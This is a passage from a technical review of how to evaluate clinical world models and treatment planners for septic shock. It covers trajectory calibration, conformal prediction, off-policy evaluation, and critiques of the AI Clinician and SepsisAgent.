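Each participant in PNP3 followed one diet, so the correlations measure how well HealthFormer predicts who will improve on the diet they were given, not who would have done better on another. Lutsker and colleagues make the same distinction and do not present HealthFormer as a causal model.

A simulator can match a trial's average result and still be wrong about which patients benefit. Suppose a trial finds that early norepinephrine cuts mortality from 30% to 25%, and two simulators both predict this. The first predicts that early norepinephrine lowers every patient's risk of death by five percentage points. The second predicts that it lowers the risk by 15 points for the older half of patients and raises it by five points for the younger half. The average reduction is five points in both, but the second simulator implies that younger patients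 should not get early norepinephrine.

Data from the trial's participants can show which simulator is right. The developers would rank the participants by predicted benefit, using only information from before randomisation, then split them in half and compare the treatment groups within each half. If norepinephrine cuts mortality by about five percentage points in both halves, the second simulator's advice is wrong for half the patients, even though it reproduced the trial perfectly.

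This takes a lot of patients. In a trial of 1,000, each half would contain about 250 people per treatment, and the difference in mortality would have a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. That is enough to detect an error as large as the one in this example, but the test could miss a simulator that was wrong by several points for every older patient.

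## Calibrating simulated trajectories

Comparing a simulator with a trial checks its average treatment effect, usually at one point in time. The doctor of the man in septic shock would see an hourly blood-pressure curve, perhaps with a shaded band around it, and the chances of several events along the way. Any of these can be wrong even when the average effect is right. Fan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty for whole trajectories among the evidence that medical world models need.

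Developers should check calibration separately at each horizon (the number of hours ahead), because pooling horizons can hide errors that cancel out. A model that predicts a 20% chance of a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg at both hour 6 and hour 48 appears perfectly calibrated in a pooled test if the true frequencies are 10% at hour 6 and 30% at hour 48.

If a shaded band contains 90% of readings at each separate hour, the whole 48-hour curve will stay inside it less than 90% of the time. If errors at different hours were independent, the chance would be 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. Real errors persist from hour to hour, so the true chance is higher, but a doctor who thinks the patient's blood pressure has a 90% chance of staying within the band for all 48 hours is still too confident.

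The probability that events occur together needs a separate check. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 20% chance of low blood pressure tomorrow and a 20% chance of fluid on the lungs. The chance of both could be anything from 0 to 20%, which matters because doctors cannot safely give much more fluid to a patient who has both. EHRWorld (Mu et al.) defines the probability of several simultaneous results as the product of their separate probabilities, given the history and the orders. That is correct only if the results are unrelated once the history and orders are known, which is unlikely for the lactate and the acidity of the same blood sample.

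Calibration also has to hold within groups of patients. A model that gives everyone a 20% risk is calibrated overall if 10% of the younger half and 30% of the older half die, but it is wrong for both halves. These errors are hard to find in small groups. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 20%, the observed frequency can easily fall between 12% and 28% by chance. Among 1,000, the range is about 17.5% to 22.5%.

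### How small errors build up

Suppose that a model overestimates mean arterial pressure by 0.5 mmHg at every hourly step, and that 95% of any existing error carries over to the next hour. The error after h hours is

e(h) = 0.95 × e(h − 1) + 0.5 = 10 × (1 − 0.95ʰ).

This gives an accumulated error of 0.5 mmHg after one hour, 2.6 after six, 7.1 after 24 and 9.1 after 48. The persistence of the error matters as much as the bias. If only 80% of the error carried over from each hour to the next, the total would never exceed 2.5 mmHg, and if all of it did, the total would reach 12 mmHg in a day.

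A test of one-hour forecasts would probably miss this bias. Suppose the model also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 3 mmHg an hour, which persist in the same way, and that its 90% band allows for these errors but not the bias. After one hour, the band contains about 90% of readings. After 24 hours, it has widened to 15 mmHg either side of the forecast, but it sits 7 mmHg too high and contains only 80% of readings.

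The bias can also change the simulated treatment. Suppose a strategy calls for norepinephrine whenever the pressure falls below 65. At hour 24, a patient whose pressure would be 60 has a simulated pressure of 67 and does not get the drug, so from then on the rollout no longer shows the treatment the patient would receive under that strategy.

### What current models report

Clin-JEPA has the most detailed results by forecast horizon. Yang and colleagues divide its error by how far the patient's true state has moved since hour 24, so a model that scores 1 is no better than assuming no change.

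| Hours ahead | 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clin-JEPA | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Same encoder, transition model trained separately | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

Clin-JEPA's relative error is stable but high. Even one hour ahead, its error is only 18% lower than that of a forecast that assumes no change. The separately trained transition model has slightly lower error than Clin-JEPA for the first 12 hours, but by hour 48 its error is twice that of the no-change forecast, so a developer who tested only short forecasts would choose the wrong model.

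These figures do not measure calibration. Distances between latent states have no clinical unit, and Clin-JEPA predicts a single expected path without probabilities. Its classifiers do output probabilities, but Yang and colleagues evaluated them with AUROC and AUPRC, which depend only on how a model ranks patients and would not change if every predicted risk were halved.

Mu and colleagues tested EHRWorld first on predicting the next results from the real history, then on simulating the whole stay from its own earlier predictions. The share of its numerical predictions within 25% of the true value fell from 80.6% to 71.6%. For GPT-5.2, the share fell from 78.9% to 67.4%, so the gap between the models grew from less than two points to more than four. EHRWorld was also fairly accurate when a value had changed by more than half since the previous step, with 69.7% of those predictions within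 25% of the true value.

A 25% margin is generous, though. A predicted mean pressure of 72 mmHg would count as correct for a patient whose actual pressure is 58, even though norepinephrine is needed at 58 and not at 72. The whole-stay score also averages over every horizon and, like Clin-JEPA's score, measures accuracy rather than calibration.

*Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* does measure calibration by horizon. Its model, EHR-WM, moves in six-hour steps, and classifiers convert its latent states into risks. The researchers first corrected the risks by Platt scaling,

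p = σ(αs + β),

where s is the classifier's raw score, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α and β are numbers fitted on validation patients. They then froze the correction, applied it to the test patients and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed_b − predicted_b|.

Here the sum runs over groups b of patients with similar predicted risks, and n_b / N is each group's share of the patients.

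Over ten steps, or 60 hours, the predicted risks stayed broadly in line with the observed frequencies, but the calibration error generally rose the further ahead the model simulated. The ranking of patients barely changed. In MIMIC-IV, the average AUROC for the timing of sepsis was 0.768 with simulated states and 0.763 with states from the real record. AUROC would therefore have been a poor measure of whether the probabilities were still reliable.

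Models that feed each prediction back in as input for the next may not be the best design for long forecasts. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* reports that, on one set of hospital records, these step-by-step models ranked outcomes better at short horizons, while a model of continuous trajectories did better at long ones. The paper suggests that this is probably because errors accumulate with each step.

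### Does the forecast use the patient's own history?

A forecast can be well calibrated without being specific to the patient. If 24% of all patients die, predicting a 24% risk for everyone is perfectly calibrated. *Patient, Place, Prior (P3)* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that distinguishes between what a forecast gets right because of the patient's own history and what it would get right for anyone.

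They applied the audit to Cancer JEPA, their model of breast tumours during drug treatment before surgery. The model uses two early MRI scans to predict the latent state of the scan taken just before the operation. A simple statistical model makes a baseline forecast, and a neural network corrects it inside the tumour, which a separate map outlines. The audit replaces one input to the neural network at a time, keeping the trained model and the patient's real outcome fixed. On the table's scale, the model's total error was 520.

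| Comparison | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own scans instead of another patient's | 1.48 | 0.09 to 2.88 |
| Own tumour map instead of another patient's | 0.99 | 0.06 to 1.88 |
| Own scans instead of the average correction from 409 training patients' scans | 0.76 | −0.67 to 2.19 |

Comparing a patient's own scans with another patient's is a weak test, because the wrong scans can make the model's predictions worse. Averaging the corrections over hundreds of patients removes most of that harm and leaves the typical course of the disease. The patient's own scans had no clear advantage over this average. Gu and colleagues conclude that the network uses the patient's history, but that they have not shown it to predict better than a population-level pattern.

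The audit covered only the correction. The baseline forecast kept the patient's own scans throughout, so the complete forecast may be more personal than the correction alone. The comparison also relied on 87 patients from a group that the researchers had already used during development, and they have not yet used their test set. Patient history seems to matter more in other data. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* found that including history raised its model's accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points in a set of primary care records but by only about 1 to 2 points in hospital records.

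The septic shock tool could undergo the same audit. The audit would compare each patient's predicted risk, based on the patient's own 24 hours of history, with the average prediction from several hundred other patients' histories under the same treatment, to see which was closer to what happened.

### Checking predictions under a treatment many patients did not receive

The tests so far all use the treatment each patient received. For the septic shock decision, the tool also has to predict what would happen if every eligible patient followed a given strategy, including those who were treated differently.

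In the 1,000-patient example, a correct model predicts that 24% would die if everyone got the drug, but 33.6% of the treated patients died. The correct model therefore seems to underestimate the risk by almost ten points, while a model that ignores severity and predicts 33.6% looks perfect.

Keogh and van Geloven proposed a method for this problem that also works for strategies lasting many hours. The developer drops each test patient once their treatment departs from the strategy. Those who remain get the weights described earlier, 1 / P(treatment received | history), multiplied over the steps. The developer then groups patients by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with its weighted death rate, Σ wY / Σ w, where w is a patient's weight and Y is 1 for patients who died and 0 for the rest. In the example, weighting brings the observed death rate back to 24%. The correct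 model now passes, and the other model's prediction of 33.6% is about ten points too high.

Weights matter when patients with the same predicted risk had different chances of getting the treatment. A model that predicts 40% for severely ill patients and 8% for the others matches the outcomes of treated patients in both groups even without weights, because only severity influenced treatment. A real model's latent state is unlikely to capture everything doctors acted on, so developers should use the weights anyway.

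Extreme weights make the check unreliable. Suppose that doctors had given the drug to only ten of the 500 mildly ill patients, so that each had a weight of 50. If none of the ten died, the weighted death rate would be 20%, and each death among them would add five percentage points. The check could hardly confirm a correct prediction of 24%, and the effective sample size of the 410 treated patients would be 39. Analysts often cap large weights to steady the result, but a cap of 10 here would raise the expected death rate to about 35%, because it leaves the mildly ill patients underrepresented. If no mildly ill patients had received the drug, the weighted rate would describe only the severely ill.

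An unrecorded confounder is worse, because the wrong model can then pass the check. In the earlier frailty example, the drug does nothing, yet the observed death rates are 40% with it and 50% without it. Weighting cannot correct this difference because nobody recorded frailty. A model that predicts those two rates passes the check, while one that correctly predicts 42% with or without the drug appears to be wrong by eight percentage points for untreated patients.

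Even small calibration errors can matter when a doctor compares two treatments. If a model overestimates the risk under fluid by two percentage points and underestimates it under norepinephrine by two, it adds four points to the apparent benefit of norepinephrine. Developers should therefore check the predicted difference in risk as well as each predicted risk.

### Ensembles, dropout and conformal prediction

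A calibration test describes groups of past patients. Developers also want a warning when an individual forecast may be unreliable. The usual methods for producing such a warning measure quite different things.

| Method | How it works | What it reflects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Draw many futures from one model | How variable the model predicts the patient's course to be | Errors in the model |
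| Ensemble | Train several models and compare their forecasts | Disagreement between the models | Errors they share |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switch off random parts of one network and predict again, several times | How much the forecast depends on those parts | Errors that remain whichever parts are off |
| Conformal prediction | Set the width of the range from errors on earlier patients | How large the errors have been | Patients and treatments unlike the earlier ones |

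Ensembles are often a sensible choice, but agreement among their members can be mistaken for certainty. Ten models trained on the same confounded records could all wrongly predict that norepinephrine lowers blood pressure. The meaning of the spread also depends on what varies within the ensemble. *A digital-twin framework for forecasting treatment-day imaging with contour uncertainty* (2026) predicts how a patient's head and neck will change during proton radiotherapy by applying changes seen in earlier patients to the current patient's scan. Each member of its ensemble is a possible course for the patient rather than a separate model. Adding more earlier patients therefore did not narrow the spread, but the patient's first follow-up scan narrowed it more than threefold in every direction. The spread correctly showed which directions were more uncertain, but it did not follow a normal distribution,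 so the developers had to count how often the true outline fell inside it.

Conformal prediction sets the width of a forecast range using the model's errors on calibration patients, who were not used for training. Suppose developers have 99 such patients and want a 90% range for blood pressure at hour 24. They calculate the model's absolute error for each patient, sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If that error is 14 mmHg, a forecast of 70 mmHg becomes a range of 56 to 84 mmHg. In general, with n patients and an accepted failure rate of α, they take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. To get a band for a whole 48-hour trajectory, they can divide each error by the typical error at that hour, then use each patient's largest result.

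The attraction, which *CONFLARE* (2024) explains for deep learning in medicine, is a statistical guarantee that the range contains the true value with a probability the user chooses. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the range will then be wide. It requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, which roughly means that they all come from the same population in no particular order.

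Coverage is an average over patients. If 80% of patients are stable and 20% are deteriorating, a 90% range could contain the true pressure for 98% of the stable patients but only 58% of the deteriorating ones. Developers can calibrate the two groups separately if they have enough patients in each.

Simulating a treatment the patient may not get weakens the guarantee, because the calibration errors come from patients whose doctors chose that treatment. Weighting those errors by 1 / P(treatment | history) can restore it, provided that the probabilities are right and no confounder is missing. The calculation also includes the new patient, whose error is unknown, so the range becomes infinitely wide if that patient's weight exceeds a fraction α of the total. For example, if doctors gave the drug to only one in 50 mildly ill patients, the calibration set might have 40 severely ill treated patients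 with a weight of 1.25 each and one mildly ill treated patient with a weight of 50. A new mildly ill patient would then have a weight of 50 out of 150, far above an α of 10%. The infinite range is no use to a doctor, but it correctly reflects that one similar patient is too little evidence to bound the error.

A change of hospital or of practice breaks exchangeability as well, and the ranges then need recalibrating on local patients.

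### An uncertainty score that fell as the errors grew

*Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Monte Carlo dropout as part of a wider study of whether forecasting models stay accurate on new people. Sensors measured the force under the feet of 165 people, 93 of whom had Parkinson's disease, as they walked. The models received 1.28 seconds of readings and predicted the readings for a third of a second, starting 0.16 seconds later. Walking is very different from septic shock, and the study involved no treatments, but the task makes it easy to change one condition at a time.

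Subramanian first split the recordings into short windows at random, which meant the training and test data could overlap. A stricter split removed the overlap but still used the same recordings for training and testing. The strictest split put all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set. The table gives the squared error relative to the normal variation in the readings.

| Split | Linear model | Simple neural network | Transformer | GRU |
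|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 0.217 | 0.146 | 0.144 | 0.123 |
| Same recordings, no overlap | 0.225 | 0.157 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| New people | 0.246 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.196 |
| Total increase | 13% | 20% | 22% | 60% |

The GRU, a recurrent network, was the most accurate of these models on random windows but the least accurate of the three neural networks on new people. Much of its advantage on random windows seems to have come from training on data from the same people. Among 54 people with more than one recording, training on a different recording of the same person cut its error from 0.218 to 0.156. It is less clear how the models used this data. Their latent states often resembled those from the same person's other recordings, but the formal test of this was not significant. A small joint-embedding model, the same general type as Clin-JEPA, had an error of 0.310 on new people,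 although Subramanian tuned it less thoroughly than the GRU and the transformer.

Testing on recordings from a different original study raised the neural networks' errors by a further 4% to 9%. Lengthening the gap before the forecast from 0.16 to 0.64 seconds raised the errors by 42% to 73%.

Missing data degraded the transformer's performance most. When Subramanian hid half of each input sequence and filled the gap with average values, the transformer's error more than tripled, from 0.179 to 0.608. Its dropout variance, which should have risen, fell by more than half, from 0.030 to 0.014. Removing half of the sensors had a similar effect, with an error of 0.652 and a variance of 0.012. The variance probably fell because average values are typical inputs for the network, so switching off parts of it changes the output little.

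Dropout variance didn't track error well on complete data either. For a given person, the correlation between the two was only 0.08 for the transformer and 0.12 for the GRU. Subramanian then used validation data to set a threshold that would reject about half of each model's forecasts. The GRU's error on the remaining forecasts fell from 0.200 to 0.183, but the transformer's rose slightly, from 0.179 to 0.182.

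The study used only eight dropout passes and did not test ensembles, and real gaps in medical records are rarely random. Still, it gives a good reason to test dropout variance on incomplete records before relying on it, because a patient whose lactate has not been measured could get a more confident forecast than one with a full set of results.

### Setting and testing an abstention rule

An abstention rule should start with checks that do not depend on the model's confidence. For the septic shock tool, the developers could require recent blood pressure and lactate measurements, a probability of at least 5% that doctors would give each treatment to a similar patient, and a minimum effective sample size for each strategy. They could then add a limit on the width of the conformal range or on ensemble disagreement.

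Developers should use validation patients to choose the thresholds for refusing to answer, then freeze those thresholds. On test patients, they should report how often the tool answers and how large its errors are, both for the patients it answers for and for those it refuses. Suppose the tool answers for 800 of 1,000 test patients, and its predicted death rate is off by two percentage points for them and by nine for the 200 it refuses. The thresholds are then excluding patients for whom the tool is less accurate. If the two errors were about the same, refusing 200 patients at random would work just as well.

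The developers next make the task harder by hiding half of the blood pressures and laboratory results, or by using records from a later year, and run the frozen rule again. The tool should refuse more often as the errors grow. When the errors tripled in Subramanian's masking test, a rule based only on the transformer's dropout variance would probably have refused less often.

For rare but serious errors, the number of test cases limits what the developers can claim. If the tool answers 300 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Errors in a predicted treatment effect are even harder to count, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both treatments. The developers can instead apply the rule for when the tool answers to participants in a randomised trial, using only information from before randomisation. Among the patients for whom the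 tool would answer, the predicted difference between the treatments should be close to the difference observed in the trial.

The rule should also apply within a rollout. With the bias in the earlier example, a developer who tolerates an error of 5 mmHg should end the displayed curve after 13 hours, even if the model can run for 48. If there is enough evidence to support the forecast for norepinephrine but not the one for fluid, the tool should show neither, because a doctor could easily take a single favourable curve as a recommendation.

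## Evaluating the treatment plans a model recommends

In the tests so far, a user has chosen which treatments to simulate. A planner such as SepsisAgent instead searches through many treatments and recommends one with a good simulated outcome. This makes model errors more harmful, because the search tends to select treatments whose benefit the model overestimates.

Suppose ten plans all have a true mortality of 30%, and the model's prediction for each has a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The lowest of the ten predictions will average about 25%, so the software will seem to have found a plan that saves five more patients in every 100. With 1,000 plans, the lowest prediction will average about 20%. A planner that picks one of 25 dose combinations every four hours for three days has more than 10²⁵ sequences to choose from.

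The search also tends to pick unusual treatments, because the model's errors are larger for them. Suppose the model correctly predicts 27% mortality for a familiar plan. Five other plans, which doctors have hardly ever used, would each lead to 32% mortality, and the model's errors for them have a standard deviation of eight percentage points. There is a 79% chance that the model will predict lower mortality for at least one of the five than for the familiar plan.

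In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a treatment policy, a rule that picks a treatment from the patient's state, on records of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. The policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the data linked aggressive treatment to poor outcomes and included almost no examples of minimal treatment.

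### Small errors can reverse a ranking

A more accurate model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that arbitrarily small errors can reverse the ranking of two actions. In its example, the first action leads to a good outcome with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/2 − ε/2, but the model gives the second a probability of 1/2 + ε/2. If ε is 0.02 and the good outcome is survival, the true chances are 50% and 49% and the model predicts 50% and 51%, so an error of two percentage points leads it to recommend the worse treatment. A model can also be completely wrong about some feature of the next state and still rank every plan correctly, if that feature has no effect on the outcome.

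What matters is the size of the error relative to the difference between the plans. Zhu and colleagues accept a recommendation only if

S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the predicted advantage over a reference plan such as usual care, B is a limit on how much model error could distort that advantage, and ξ allows for error in estimating S, for example from running too few simulations. In small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, this rule cut harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests.

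A useful value of B would be hard to find for real patients. One of the paper's bounds adds up the transition errors along the rollout. If the predicted probabilities could be wrong by one percentage point at each of 18 steps, each plan's predicted survival could be off by up to 18 points, more than the difference between most treatments. That is a worst case, but tightening the bound takes a lot of data. The amount grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so confirming an advantage of two points takes about four times as much data as confirming one of four.

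### Penalties and dose limits

Pessimistic planning makes uncertain plans look worse, so that the search is less likely to choose them. Two well-known methods, MOPO and MOReL, date from 2020, and their developers tested them on simulated robots. MOPO reduces the reward at each step:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the model's uncertainty about what follows action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL instead uses disagreement within an ensemble to label each combination of state and action as known or unknown. A rollout that reaches an unknown combination stops there with a very low reward. Under MOPO, a large predicted benefit can still outweigh the penalty.

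Pessimism protects patients from bad unfamiliar plans, but it also rules out good ones. The table extends the earlier example by adding a penalty to the predicted mortality of unfamiliar plans. The middle column shows the chance of choosing one of the five worse plans. The last column shows the chance of choosing a single unfamiliar plan that replaces those five and would cut mortality to 20%.

| Penalty | Chooses a worse plan | Chooses the better plan |
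|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 81% |
| 8 points (one standard deviation) | 23% | 45% |
| 16 points (two standard deviations) | 2% | 13% |

Neither method corrects errors that the whole ensemble shares.

Zhu and colleagues compared a general pessimistic rule with their own on tasks in which a language model calls software tools. With one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, average success was 63% without a world model, 76% with the pessimistic rule and 92% with theirs. But on one of the three benchmarks, the pessimistic rule did worse than using no world model, with 42% success against 69%. These tasks have little in common with treating septic shock, but the results show that a general penalty can be a poor substitute for checking the particular decision.

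Hard dose limits are simpler, and a doctor can check them without understanding the model. But a maximum norepinephrine dose would not have prevented the undertreatment that Gottesman and colleagues found, so the tool also needs a minimum, such as a rule against recommending no treatment when mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg. The drawback is that an occasional patient will need a dose outside the limits. If many recommendations are exactly at a limit, the developers should check whether the model overestimates the benefit of doses beyond it.

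They can also restrict the search to treatments that doctors commonly choose. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate clinicians. Their system samples eight treatments from this model, and a separate model picks the one with the highest estimated value, preferring treatments on which its two internal estimates roughly agree. When a simpler network proposed the treatments instead, this preference lowered the policy's estimated value from 0.769 to 0.711 on a scale where death counts −1 and survival 1, a drop equivalent to about three percentage points of survival. The preference may have ruled out some good treatments or just removed an overestimate, and the records are not enough to tell which.

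### Estimating a plan's results from past records

Off-policy evaluation estimates from past records how patients would have fared under a policy that their clinicians did not follow. The basic method is importance sampling, which Gottesman and colleagues write as

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, with wₙ = Π πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

Rₙ is the outcome of patient n, πₑ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, and π_b is the probability that clinicians would. If the policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, the weights are the same as those used earlier to check calibration, and a patient whose doctors departed from the policy even once gets zero weight.

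Positivity weakens over a long stay, so few patients' treatment matches the model's plan throughout. If clinicians' choices match the plan with probability 0.7 at each of 18 four-hourly steps, the chance of a complete match is 0.7¹⁸, or 0.16%. Of 10,000 patients, about 16 would have a complete match, and each would be weighted to represent 614 patients. If three of the 16 died, the estimated mortality under the plan would be 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 46%. At a matching probability of 0.9, about 1,500 patients would have a complete match.

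In the test set that Gottesman and colleagues used, an average of only 25 of 3,855 patients received the treatment the learned policy recommended at every step. These patients were also atypical, with stays averaging 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the full treatment of only 167 patients. The *guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* point out that the effective sample size depends on the policy being evaluated as well as on the size of the database.

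A doubly robust estimate also uses a model of the outcome. For a single decision, it is the average over patients of

V̂(s) + w × [R − Q̂(s, a)],

where V̂(s) is the predicted outcome under the new policy and Q̂(s, a) is the predicted outcome under the treatment the patient received. Suppose that the model predicts a mortality of 24% under the policy, but the weighted average of its errors shows that five points more patients died than it predicted. The estimate becomes 29%. With enough data, it is correct if either the outcome model or the treatment probabilities are correct, provided that no confounder is missing. With very few matching patients, the correction is mostly noise.

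Such an estimate can look precise even when it depends on very few patients. On 500 test patients from MIMIC-III, Pei and colleagues' policy scored 0.214 higher than clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), which, taken literally, would cut mortality from 15% to less than 5%. But the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The interval is narrow partly because the calculation treats the fitted models as fixed. Even the network trained only to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences at each step multiply. Another comparison policy scored 1.136, although the highest possible value is 1.

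A second method, using only the outcome models, also favoured the policy. Pei and colleagues find this reassuring but acknowledge that both methods use the same outcome predictions, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

For patients at a Beijing hospital, they blended each policy with the clinicians' estimated habits until the weights became less extreme. With the simpler network, the effective sample size stayed above 97 in test groups of about 190. Choosing treatments by estimated value then had no clear advantage over imitating clinicians, with a difference of 0.010 (−0.046 to 0.062). Keeping a policy close to current practice makes it easier to evaluate but limits how much it can improve on that practice.

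Developers can avoid the shortage of matching patients by running the policy in the simulator. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment on a simulated patient, evaluates its policies both ways and notes that the simulated results depend on the model's accuracy. The model errors that led the search to choose a plan can also raise that plan's score in the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues used a model of this kind to estimate their policy's value and got about 70. On the same scale, current care scored 30, and preventing every death would have scored about 50.

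Developers can make the estimates more informative in two ways. They can evaluate the chosen plan with a second model trained on different patients, which removes the apparent benefit caused by random errors but not by confounding. They can also score obviously bad policies, such as random treatment, to check whether the method gives them low scores.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn a sepsis policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues summarised each four-hour period of a patient's stay as one of 750 states and divided fluid and vasopressor doses into 25 combinations. From MIMIC-III, they estimated how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. The resulting table of probabilities was a simple patient world model that didn't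 use a neural network. They then calculated which policy would give the highest expected 90-day survival, scoring survival as +100 and death as −100.

"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" reported that the AI policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment. In a second database, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended.

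Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) questioned these results in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that in most of the paper's 500 runs, a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the clinicians. They attributed this to the weighting, which largely ignores patients whose doctors acted differently from the policy. If very sick patients die despite good care, those deaths count against the clinicians but hardly affect a policy that would have treated the patients differently.

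Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the average pressure may look normal, and the software could learn to recommend vasopressors for patients with normal pressure. They built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours.

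Gottesman and colleagues had described some of these problems months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, and three of that paper's authors, Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, were among their co-authors. In their data, too, giving no treatment looked best under one estimator. They also tested the argument that a policy must be good if patients treated as it recommends die less often. Patients also died less often when their treatment was close to what a random policy or a no-treatment policy would recommend, mainly because doctors give high doses to the sickest patients. The learned policies were also unstable. When they regrouped patients into 100 states from a different random start, the new policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

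In their 2019 reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explained that evaluating a no-drug policy keeps only the patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that this selection could not explain the AI policy's score, because that policy gave more vasopressors than doctors did. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model, and that one patient's chart proves little.

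The reply addresses the single chart better than it addresses the weighting. Even if a policy often recommends vasopressors, the patients whose treatment matches it may mostly be ones who were going to do well, and the reply does not compare those patients with the rest. Komorowski and colleagues also defended the recommendations as realistic because, in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended treatment. But if only 5% of doctors choose the recommended treatment at each step, one patient in 8,000 will match for three steps in a row.

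To show that the transition table was accurate, the AI Clinician's developers simulated patients under the clinicians' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. This is a good test of forecasting under usual care, but it does not test the treatments the AI policy recommends. The developers agreed that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for clinical use. Some of them later worked on rules for detecting unsafe doses and on how doctors react to the system's advice.

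### SepsisAgent

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SepsisAgent, a more recent planner that combines a language model with a patient world model trained on MIMIC-IV. SepsisAgent uses the same four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations as the AI Clinician. The language model proposes up to three treatments at a time, and the world model predicts the patient's condition four hours later under each. The language model can then propose more treatments or prescribe one.

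Training had three stages:

1. The language model practised predicting death in hospital and the need for vasopressors, and recommending a single treatment, on about 100,000 examples with explanations written by GPT-4.1.
2. It imitated about 1,000 examples of the full loop, each ending with the treatment that the real doctor chose.
3. It treated simulated patients in the world model and learned from the resulting rewards, using about 3,000 trajectories.

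The training seems to matter, since giving other language models access to the same world model had mixed results, and one model's doubly robust score fell from 8.17 to 4.05. Wu and colleagues found that models without this training tended to recommend too much fluid or vasopressor in order to raise blood pressure immediately. In a sample of 241 stays, three such models overdosed in 7% to 10% of stays, compared with 0.8% for SepsisAgent.

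The table gives results for 725 test stays. Higher is better for the three value estimates, which are comparable only within a column. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the total weight, and WPDIS does so separately at each step. An underdose means no vasopressor and little or no fluid at a mean pressure below 55 mmHg. An overdose means a high vasopressor dose at a mean pressure above 95 mmHg.

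| Policy | Doubly robust | WIS | WPDIS | Underdoses | Overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| AI Clinician | 5.98 | 9.94 | 9.88 | 0.53% | 2.34% |
| WD3QNE, an earlier learned policy | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 | 1.11% | 1.49% |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 0.08% | 0.14% |

SepsisAgent has the best score on two of the three estimates, but the comparison includes no confidence intervals or effective sample sizes. The low rate of unsafe doses is more persuasive, since anyone can check a dose against a rule. But at about 12 decisions per stay, the difference in overdoses between SepsisAgent and the clinicians is only about four decisions. The rules also cover only extreme errors; for example, leaving a patient untreated at 58 mmHg would not count as an underdose.

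One of the paper's own examples suggests that the planner can act on simulator errors. A 76-year-old man had a mean pressure of 70 mmHg, a lactate of 2.6 mmol/L and a platelet count of 151. SepsisAgent simulated three amounts of fluid, all without a vasopressor:

| Fluid | Lactate after 4 hours | Urine over 4 hours | Platelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3 | 56 ml | 59 |
| Medium | 2.8 | 1,719 ml | 220 |
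| Very high | 1.3 | 679 ml | 181 |

It chose the very high dose, citing the fall in lactate and the rise in blood pressure. But fluid could not plausibly make urine output rise thirtyfold and then drop by more than half, or cut the platelet count by more than half at the lowest dose. The next simulated state included a liver enzyme level of −10.7, which is impossible. The man's oxygen saturation was also only 91% on pure oxygen, which is a good reason to be careful with fluid.

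Off-policy evaluation on the same database may not reveal such problems. Wu and colleagues kept the test patients out of training, which guards against memorisation, but the training and test patients share unrecorded confounders. In the earlier frailty example, a simulator trained on most of the records would recommend the useless drug, and an evaluation on the remaining records would show the same apparent ten-point benefit. Testing again on MIMIC-III helps little because those records come from the same Boston hospital.

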